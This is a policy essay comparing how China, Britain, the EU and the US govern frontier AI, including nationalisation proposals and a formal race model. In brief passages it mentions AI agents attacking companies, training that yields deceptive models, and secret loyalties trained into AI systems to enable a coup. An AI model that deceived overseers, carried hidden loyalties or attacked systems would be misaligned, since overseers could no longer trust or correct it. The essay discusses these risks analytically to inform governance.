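Seven Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023. If a public service could shape opinion or mobilise people, the company providing it must assess the service's security and register it. In practice, the company needs the regulator's agreement before launching the service. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

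A technical standard from 2024 sets out the test. The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions and tests the model on 1,000 drawn from it. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The standard lists violations of "core socialist values" as the first risk. A model could pass this test and still be very capable at hacking, whereas the American threshold measures only cyber skills. Chinese standards bodies have since published guidance on weapons and loss of human control, but this guidance has less force than the registration rule.

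The measures exempt companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so the measures would not have covered an accident in testing like OpenAI's in July. Officials added this exemption to an earlier draft after companies and academics commented. This fits Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), which describes how ministries, scholars and companies influence the rules before the Communist Party settles them.

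### Civil-military fusion

Civil-military fusion is the Chinese policy of having the armed forces and the civilian economy share technology, staff and facilities. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and has chaired the commission in charge of it since 2017. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan applies the policy to AI. The plan also calls for the market to lead AI development and lists open source among its basic principles.

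Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University studied more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). State-owned defence companies and research institutes remained prominent, but many smaller firms without declared state ownership also won contracts. Because the military can buy through tenders, it does not need to own its suppliers. It also has less need to threaten them than the Pentagon had with Anthropic, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation to support state intelligence work.

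The contracts show that the Chinese military can find civilian suppliers, and under the law a supplier would have trouble refusing. The contracts don't show that every Chinese AI company works for the military, as the policy is sometimes taken to mean.

### Technology, travel and open weights

China controls technology exports through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted items. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing for the sale of TikTok, the Commerce Ministry added recommendation algorithms and some AI interfaces to the catalogue, so exporting them now requires a licence. The 2020 Export Control Law also covers controlled items that a Chinese citizen supplies to a foreigner, similar to the American rule on deemed exports.

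Moving a company abroad does not necessarily free it from Chinese government control. Manus, an AI firm founded in China, relocated to Singapore before Meta bought it for $2 billion, and the Chinese government demanded that Meta undo the purchase. According to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad. Some previously only had to report their trips. Officials decide who needs approval based on people's importance to the country rather than their rank.

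The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that the requirement now extends to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and neither establishes how many people are affected. Published rules that took effect on September 15 are better documented. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that they allow exit bans on people deemed to endanger China's industrial or technological security.

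The state also promotes open weights. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 supports open-source communities and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to them. This is compatible with the travel limits because a released model mostly gives foreigners the finished product, while a researcher also knows how to build the next one. As a result, scientists abroad can easily download a Chinese model but may be unable to host the person who trained it.

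The limits may also defeat their purpose. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that ambitious engineers could leave earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict.

### Is China running a single project?

The case for a national AI project in the United States is stronger if China already has one, but China does not appear to. DeepSeek (which grew out of a hedge fund), Alibaba, Moonshot and others sell competing models, undercut each other's prices and publish weights that their rivals can study. A single national project would presumably pool computing power, divide the work between companies and keep the results secret. *Full Stack* (2025), by Kyle Chan and colleagues at RAND, describes state support for everything from chips to applications, which is industrial policy for a whole sector rather than management of one programme.

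The better evidence of state direction of companies comes from restrictions on them. The Chinese state can keep a founder from leaving the country or undo the sale of a company, and it may also influence which chips companies buy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while trying to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If companies turned down better chips at the government's request, that would be a strong form of direction, but his remark does not establish why the orders were low.

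China therefore seems to combine strong state control with AI capability spread across separate developers. Its commercial developers do not behave like divisions of a single enterprise. A secret military project could still exist, and the behaviour of commercial developers is only weak evidence against one. The state could also tighten its control quickly, so an American planner has more reason to watch for pooled computing or a sudden end to open releases than to assume that unification has already happened.

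### Britain's testing by agreement

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory power to demand a model. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most had yet to give the institute pre-release access. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

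The developer gives the institute access to a model, sometimes without its usual safeguards, and the institute tells the developer what it finds. Developers get free work from specialists, some of whom have government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. They also get some say over timing, because the institute has no legal powers and must stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests.

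The institute publishes research, selected evaluations and Inspect, a free software framework that others can use to run their own tests. It does not certify that a model is safe, and outsiders cannot tell which results it has withheld.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by September 2026. Ministers can block the purchase of a British AI company on national security grounds, and the communications regulator can ask a court to restrict an online service that breaks the Online Safety Act. Neither power was designed to block the release of a model over its hacking ability.

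Relying on agreement has caused fewer problems than might be expected, because the main developers have mostly cooperated. A statute would matter if they refused, or if a foreign government told them not to cooperate. The Ministry of Defence sets its own policy on military use, which requires "context appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify and attack targets. The ministry can relax this policy on its own, as the Pentagon can with its directive.

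### The EU's powers and the military exclusion

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so France can build an autonomous weapon without the Commission's approval. Because the exclusion requires exclusive use, an army's system comes under the Act if civilian police later use it for ordinary law enforcement, and a general-purpose model is not exempt just because one of its customers is a defence ministry.

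The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now:

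1. demand documents and information from the developer;
2. evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, with access through an interface or to the source code;
3. require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
4. fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On paper, this gives the Commission more power over American developers than any US statute written for AI provides. Its main weakness is that the Commission controls little beyond access to the European market. It can keep a model out of Europe, but it cannot make a foreign company supply one. A secret American restriction could also prevent the Commission from using its powers. The June 12 order against Anthropic would have barred Commission inspectors, who are usually foreign nationals. If the Commission's enforcement powers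 had been in force then, EU law could have required access that American law forbade.

The EU AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and most work on any model before it reaches the market. Developers of open models are also exempt from some documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic risk, so the exemption is narrowest for the models that matter most to security.

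### Reactions to the June shutdown

British and European politicians reacted to the American order within a day. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) quotes Al Carns, among others. Carns, who had just resigned as Britain's armed forces minister, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had lost access to technology they had been trying out. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, thought such a cut-off was inevitable and blamed Britain for putting AI safety ahead of capability. Benjamin Haddad, France's Europe minister, wanted more investment so that Europe would not remain a market for technology controlled elsewhere.

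The European Commission said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Researchers quoted in the same article disagreed about how Europe should respond. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot match models like Mythos. He proposes securing access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats.

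The trade threats are the important part of Röttger's proposal. A hospital's contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because Anthropic could not lawfully honour it. Only a commitment from Washington, or a consequence that Washington wanted to avoid, would have protected European customers. Building European models avoids that problem, but Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Mistral, the leading French developer, has fallen far behind and that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen added that Europe would need several European providers, because companies may stop releasing open weights.

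The immediate damage was small. *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (IO+, Netherlands, 2026) noted that the models were only days old, so probably no European company had built its business on them. The same order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years would be much more serious.

European governments have since announced more than they have built. The Commission's Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI, published on July 7, acknowledges that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities and that opaque processes often determine who gets access to them (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*). Larger plans predate the shutdown. The EU announced funding for very large AI data centres in February 2025, and Britain created its Sovereign AI Unit the same year. The shutdown strengthened the case for both,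 but Commerce lifted its restriction after 18 days, which removed some of the urgency.

Companies changed even less, at least at first. Francesca Musiani of France's National Centre for Scientific Research says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most European businesses still put performance and productivity ahead of sovereignty. In May, shortly before the order, the French defence company Thales agreed to work with Google on a "sovereign cloud" for Germany. Analysts in the article see growing interest in mixing American and local suppliers. That seems sensible for most companies. A bank with an adequate open-weight model on its own servers can keep working through a shutdown and still use the better American model the rest of the time.

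### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks on AI, but these did not lead to a lasting series. The present dialogue began in September 2026. On September 20, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, in talks that left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their existing trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handles economic policy, led the Chinese side.

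During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to continue the talks. According to China's account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's report uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The disagreement over the name hardly affects the substance, but it suggests that each government was writing for its own public.

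On November 10 Bessent described a slightly larger agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department announced its new limits on remote access to advanced chips. Chinese officials said the limits violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures.

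Trump and Xi nevertheless met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The most concrete result came from a television interview on November 20, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also described the agreement as a rule about "major military actions", which is much narrower. An automatic gun on a ship, for example, might break only the first version. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor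 compliance. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement appears in no written statement released after the talks. By comparison, the White House recorded in writing President Biden's 2024 understanding with Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The next round of the dialogue was due on November 27, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. There is no public confirmation that it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

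### Has the security argument helped?

Treating AI as a security matter probably helped to start the talks. Governments that disagree about almost everything else can both want an incident channel, because it addresses a familiar military fear that one side will mistake an accident for an attack. OpenAI's agents attacked an American company in July. Such agents could attack a Chinese company next, and Beijing would want to know quickly that nobody had ordered it.

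Security policy is also the main grievance between China and the United States. An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports. The chip limits affect China's access to advanced computing power, which it values highly. Rented data centres abroad were expected to supply nearly a third of that power by the end of 2027, according to an Institute for Progress estimate in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Yet on November 24 China extended its pause on export curbs for several critical minerals. The dispute has strained the relationship but not ended the dialogue, perhaps because the trade officials conducting the talks had other business to protect.

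The secrecy more clearly harms what China and the United States can agree to. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. China could bring its published testing standard to that discussion, but the American side would have trouble explaining its tests while the benchmark and the framework remain secret. Trump's dislike of regulation would stand in the way of binding commitments even without the secrecy. But officials could publish a description of the framework without regulating anyone, and Bessent's promised exchange of testing practices will be limited until they do.

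## One national project or several developers

China appears to have several competing developers, but some Americans want the United States to have a single AI project. Their reasons range from beating China to taking AI away from its billionaire owners. Some of the plans would centralise much less than their names suggest.

### Proposals for central control

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that the US government would take charge of advanced AI within a few years. He thought no startup could protect such systems from Chinese spies. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, published by Faster, Please!, summarises the project he predicted as a government-led but voluntary consortium of the AI laboratories and leading cloud providers. Participation might not stay voluntary for long. Anthropic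 was free to refuse the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, but it lost its military business by doing so.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons). The program would have given AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts and top priority for supplies under the Defense Production Act. The companies would have kept their owners and continued to compete, so the plan resembled military procurement more than the original Manhattan Project.

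Calls for public ownership in 2026 came mostly from the left. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public built AI through its collective work and should own the industry if taxpayers have to rescue it. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) would also wait for investors to lose faith. Waiting makes nationalisation cheaper, but the state would then take over only after the companies had failed commercially, and the timing of that failure is largely unrelated to when their models become dangerous.

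The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for immediate nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a Zeteo column of October 30. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model over the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. In his reading, Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to kill up to 50 people. This is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful. He is more persuasive when he says that people outside the laboratories cannot tell whether the companies' warnings are honest or a way to raise the share price.

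Many readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and proposed using the Defense Production Act to confiscate the companies. But the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and compensation for Anthropic alone could approach $2 trillion. His earlier Forever Wars essay, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, explains two further obstacles: the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952, and Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

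The earlier essay therefore suggests a slower route. If the companies need a rescue, the government could use its bargaining power to set nearly confiscatory contract prices, or it could put the companies into receivership. This is more realistic than seizing a healthy company, but it depends on a crash that may not happen.

Partial ownership has wider support. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a tax equal to half the equity of AI and robotics companies with gross receipts above $200 million, according to the American Action Forum. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) asks how anyone would separate a large technology company's AI business from the rest, and how the fund could pay out 5 per cent a year when the bill forbids it to sell shares. President Trump has shown interest in a version in which companies would give up shares voluntarily.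 The government's 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel rose in value from $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year, according to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*

A state that owns shares in a developer loses money when it delays that developer's models. Schneier and Sanders (2026) warned in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that companies would give up stock because they expected favourable policies in return. They preferred to tax the energy that AI uses and to build public models alongside the private ones. They wrote this in June, two months before they made a case for nationalisation.

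Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts government stakes, subsidies, procurement and export controls as early forms of nationalisation, and concludes that it has already begun. That definition is too broad to be much use here, since it treats the government's customers, creditors and subsidiaries alike. Kalash also suggests small non-voting stakes, which would give the public some of the profits without giving officials control over the models.

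### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The department is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models in one platform for scientists to use on problems in fields such as energy and materials. It has signed collaboration agreements with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

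The mission shares state resources with developers without taking over their companies. The companies can still compete with one another and decide which commercial models to train and when to release them. Forever Wars dismisses the mission as a way of giving AI companies public data for training, which is an objection to a subsidy rather than a takeover. If developers later came to depend on the department's data or computers, the department could gain influence over them by attaching conditions to their use.

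### A model of the race

Supporters of a single project often argue that competition makes developers careless. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put that argument into mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, several teams race to build a decisive AI system, and four quantities determine the risk:

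- the number of teams, *n*;
- each team's skill, *c*, between 0 and a maximum *μ*, which measures how quickly it could build the system if it took no precautions;
- each team's safety effort, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its system causes no disaster;
- enmity, *e*, between 0 and 1, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it.

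Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and everyone bears the winner's risk of disaster, 1 − *s*.

Suppose team A has skill 0.8 and team B has skill 0.6. Both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety effort of 0.9, its score is −0.1. B can beat that score with a safety effort of 0.69, an outcome it values at 0.69. Letting A win would be worth only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to B, so B cuts its safety effort and wins.

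A therefore has to cut its own precautions until B no longer gains by undercutting it, which happens when A's safety effort equals the gap in skill divided by enmity:

*s* = 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4

B would now need an effort below 0.2 to win, but conceding gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A wins, with a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If a third team with skill 0.7 enters, the gap between A and its closest rival falls to 0.1. A's effort then falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent, even though the new team never wins.

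The average risk depends on what the teams know. Let skills be spread evenly between 0 and *μ*. If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, the risk is 1 − *μ* ÷ (*ne*), or zero where that is negative. If everybody knows every team's skill, and *e* is no larger than *μ*, the average risk is

1 − [*μ* ÷ (*e*(*n* + 1))] × [1 − (1 − *e* ÷ *μ*)^(*n* + 1)]

With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, these formulas give the following risks:

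| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |

When the teams know nothing about their own or one another's skill, a team's precautions matter only if it wins. With more teams, each is less likely to win, but a slight increase in speed still improves its chances by the same amount, so it gives up more safety for speed. When the teams know one another's skill, adding teams makes it more likely that the leader has a close rival.

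Knowing rivals' skill raises the risk. A team that knows nothing about its rivals gives up some safety for a slightly better chance of winning. A close runner-up that knows the leader's skill can work out exactly how much safety it must give up to win, so the leader has to cut its own precautions first. A team that knows it has a long lead is more careful, but it can't be more than perfectly safe, so the careful leaders don't offset the reckless ones.

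### What the model assumes

The result depends heavily on assuming a single winner. If the second developer to build a powerful system could still earn most of the benefits, it would have much less reason to cut corners. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a developer down. In practice, some safety research helps produce the reliable systems customers want, so it sets a developer back less than the model assumes. The teams in the model also make their choices only once, and they cannot sign an agreement or answer to a regulator.

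In the model, the risk rises when teams know their rivals' skill. Inspectors who could verify each team's precautions would provide a different kind of information and might make an agreement possible. The model is therefore an argument against leaking a team's progress to its rivals, but not against inspection.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a later model in which players deploy early, however large the potential catastrophe. In ordinary investment theory, the more a mistake would cost, the more a company gains by waiting. But in this model the winner gains a large advantage and everyone shares the disaster, so a player who waits gives up that advantage and may still be harmed by a rival's mistake.

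The Armstrong model puts the risk at zero when there is only one team, because there is no race. This favours a single project, but a government can merge only the developers under its authority. Suppose governments merged five teams into two national projects, and enmity rose from 0.5 to 1 because each state considered the other's victory as bad as a disaster. If the teams had full knowledge of one another's skill, the average risk would be 67 per cent both before and after the mergers.

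A merger could still reduce the risk if it pooled enough talent to give one side a long lead. This is the best argument for a national project in the model. At an enmity of 1, though, the leader would take full precautions only if the gap in skill were 1, the largest possible in the example. The model also leaves out what the winner does with its power after a safe victory, which is the concern behind several of the main objections to a single project.

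### One target and fewer outside checks

A spy who broke into a single national project could get the country's best work in one place, and an attack on its data centres could stop that work altogether. Supporters can reply that one site is easier to guard than five. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its best model to a thief in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. A single project could be four times as leaky as any one company and still do slightly better. (These figures are for illustration.)

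Protection against theft is a good argument for a single national project, because a thief needs only one copy of a strong model and each additional developer is another place to steal one. The argument does not apply to mistakes. If a national project adopted a training method that produced deceptive models, all its models might have the same fault. Several developers using different methods could at least compare their models.

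A national project would probably also be secret. In 2026 outside researchers investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Researchers on a classified project, however, could go to prison for describing it to a journalist, and they would have no rival laboratory to join. Outside investigators would need clearances from the agency they were investigating.

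A government can still create competition inside its own project. In 1952 the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos, and each laboratory still reviews the other's warheads. Two AI laboratories could likewise check each other's models. They would be well placed to find technical faults, but they would be a weak check on an improper order from the president, to whom both would answer.

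### Provocation and sabotage

A rival state may sabotage an American AI project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adapts nuclear deterrence to AI and argues that a national bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would invite such sabotage. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly interfere with training, launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling of data centres, and finally bomb them. Large data centres are hard to hide. The paper recommends that governments state in advance what would provoke each response and build data centres away from cities.

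Deterrence by sabotage requires each side to know how close the other is to a decisive system. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot reveal a new algorithm that makes existing chips much more effective. A state might miss a real bid for dominance, or mistake an ordinary training run for one and start a war. Several developers with scattered data centres would be harder to disable than one project, which protects them from attack but also weakens the threat of attack as a deterrent.

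*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the argument that a country should race because its rivals will race regardless. On that view, the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so a country that held back might face a slower rival.

Supporters of a national project can answer that private development already provokes China. American officials describe the companies as contestants in a race with China, and the Pentagon buys their models, so Beijing has little reason to distinguish them from the state. A single project would also give China one counterpart that could promise to stop and keep that promise. This is a reasonable argument for a project that the government announces with an offer of inspections, but it does not fit the commission's 2024 proposal,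 which openly aimed to win the race.

### AI-assisted seizure of power

People who seize power have usually needed a great deal of help. Soldiers have to obey them, and officials have to keep the government running. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do much of this work, so that a small group would no longer need to persuade so many people. They describe three dangers:

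1. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him.
2. Someone could train secret loyalties into AI systems, which might then pass them on as they helped to build later systems.
3. A small group could have sole access to AI abilities that help with a coup, such as planning, hacking and weapons design.

A single project would make three problems worse. One chain of command could give the models their instructions, fewer outsiders could check them for secret loyalties, and nobody else would have comparable AI to resist with.

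The head of a private company could also attempt a coup, and no constitution limits his authority over the company's models. Supporters of a national project can also propose rules to prevent one. Congress could require the models to refuse unlawful orders, let independent teams search for secret loyalties, and give several branches of government their own access. Davidson and his co-authors also recommend such safeguards. But officials would have to accept them before the project succeeded, and might be able to remove them afterwards with little resistance.

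In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of AI in any case, as they have with other powerful weapons. He therefore wants security measures that also distribute some of the power. On this view, whether anyone outside the executive branch can still refuse matters more than whether the state gets involved.

### The case against government control

Adam Thierer opposes state stakes and partnerships as well as outright ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He makes four arguments:

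1. Competition between companies discovers which ideas work, and officials who pick one design cut that process short.
2. Companies under state control spend their effort on pleasing politicians.
3. The United States became a technological leader through private investment, so it would gain nothing by copying more centralised countries.
4. Officials with power over AI companies could censor what the models tell people.

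As evidence of political favour, Thierer cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board in the late 1970s and helped to abolish it. Kahn found that regulators responsible for an industry's performance came to equate the public interest with the interests of existing companies. On censorship, Thierer points to the current chairman of the communications regulator, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. He also notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open, so even a small stake can give officials influence over a company's decisions.

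David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also warned against nationalisation while Trump was considering public stakes (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The AI Now Institute, which is very critical of the AI companies, likewise points out that promoting a national monopoly does not necessarily make a country more competitive.

The best reply to Thierer is that markets reward discovery but do not make a developer pay for a disaster that affects everybody. Competition did not prevent the breaches of 2026 and may have contributed to them. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the open competition he describes is already limited. His argument on censorship is harder to answer. Preventing a cyberattack does not require officials to control what a model tells people about politics, which is a good reason to limit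 any regulator to a short list of physical and cyber dangers.

Thierer accepts generally applicable regulation, so he and the supporters of a review agency differ mainly over licensing. Kahn's experience at the Civil Aeronautics Board is a warning for those supporters too, because the board regulated airlines without owning them.

### Four designs compared

A review agency would leave the developers in private hands, and Rasser wants Congress to create one around CAISI. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release and publish unclassified findings. For an urgent threat, it could complete an emergency review in 72 hours and impose a temporary order, which it would have to justify in writing within 30 days. The developer could challenge an order in court, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline.

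Rasser also proposes remedies that might range from a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak to temporary limits on access for a dangerous ability behind weak safeguards. In June 2026 the government could have used one of these instead of an order that took two models offline. To keep companies and politicians from controlling the agency, its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms and could not move straight into the industry. Public funds would pay for it, and several competing evaluators would do the tests.

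The agency would need far more money than CAISI has. By Rasser's account, CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, whereas an adequate budget would be $84 million to $100 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a weaker framework, in which CAISI must test every model but cannot block any, and developers can go ahead if CAISI misses the deadline. Under such a rule, a president who disliked the tests could defeat them by cutting CAISI's budget. Rasser's emergency orders have the same weakness, because they expire when a deadline passes.

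The table compares his agency with three alternatives.

| Design | Who decides | Who can appeal | What is public | If the government is the abuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | The president and the project's managers | Hardly anyone, because no separate developer exists | Whatever officials declassify | Congress and the courts can intervene, if they find out |
| Statutory review agency | The agency, under standards set by Congress | The developer, in court | Unclassified findings on each review | Courts can cancel an unjustified order, but the agency may have no say over the state's own use of AI |
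| Voluntary testing | The developer, under pressure from officials | Nobody formally, though a developer can decline | Whatever the parties choose to release | A developer can refuse, and risks retaliation |
| International body | Member governments, advised by inspectors | Governments, but probably not companies | Summaries that members agree to publish | Other members can object, but a powerful one can leave |

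The voluntary arrangement depends most on personal relationships. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how the White House asked Anthropic in spring 2026 not to give more organisations access to Mythos. The White House had no legal power to insist, and Anthropic could in theory have refused. Such an arrangement allows quick, flexible decisions when a developer trusts the government, but it gives the developer no protection if the two have quarrelled.

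An international body is the only design that directly addresses rivalry between states. Many proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. That agency can inspect and report, but the UN Security Council decides on enforcement, and the United States and China can both veto its decisions. An AI agency with the same structure could catch a small country breaking the rules but could hardly compel the United States or China, the countries that matter most. It might still help those two keep an agreement they both wanted by giving each some assurance that the other was complying. Rasser suggests starting with allies, who would recognise one another's security tests and later adopt common standards.

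A review agency protects developers from arbitrary treatment better than the other designs do. It protects the public from the government less well, because a president could still buy an approved model and use it for surveillance. Congress would have to regulate military and police use separately. The agency's independence is also uncertain, because a series of Supreme Court decisions since 2020 has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. The duty to publish findings, with a right to go to court, may therefore be more durable than the fixed terms.

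### Congress after the November elections

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the best-known AI bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026, before the November 3 elections. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment.

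Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that also triggers the EU's strictest duties. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and that courts could dissolve a company that broke the law.

The bill would leave developers in private hands, but in some ways it would give the state more control than Rasser's plan. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, explains that the department's secretary would get complete access to the laboratories' computers and buildings and could redefine "advanced" AI as the technology changed. The president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will, so a president who wanted to punish one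 company or favour another could do so more easily through this department than through an agency with fixed terms and deadlines.

Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants the pause and the ban to top her party's agenda on its first day in control of Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a bill backed by all 56 Democratic senators would still need four Republican votes, and Trump could then veto it.

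Lawmakers have concentrated on narrower measures since the elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. Members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate incidents and inform Congress quickly. House leaders of both parties also support adding chip export limits to the annual defence bill.

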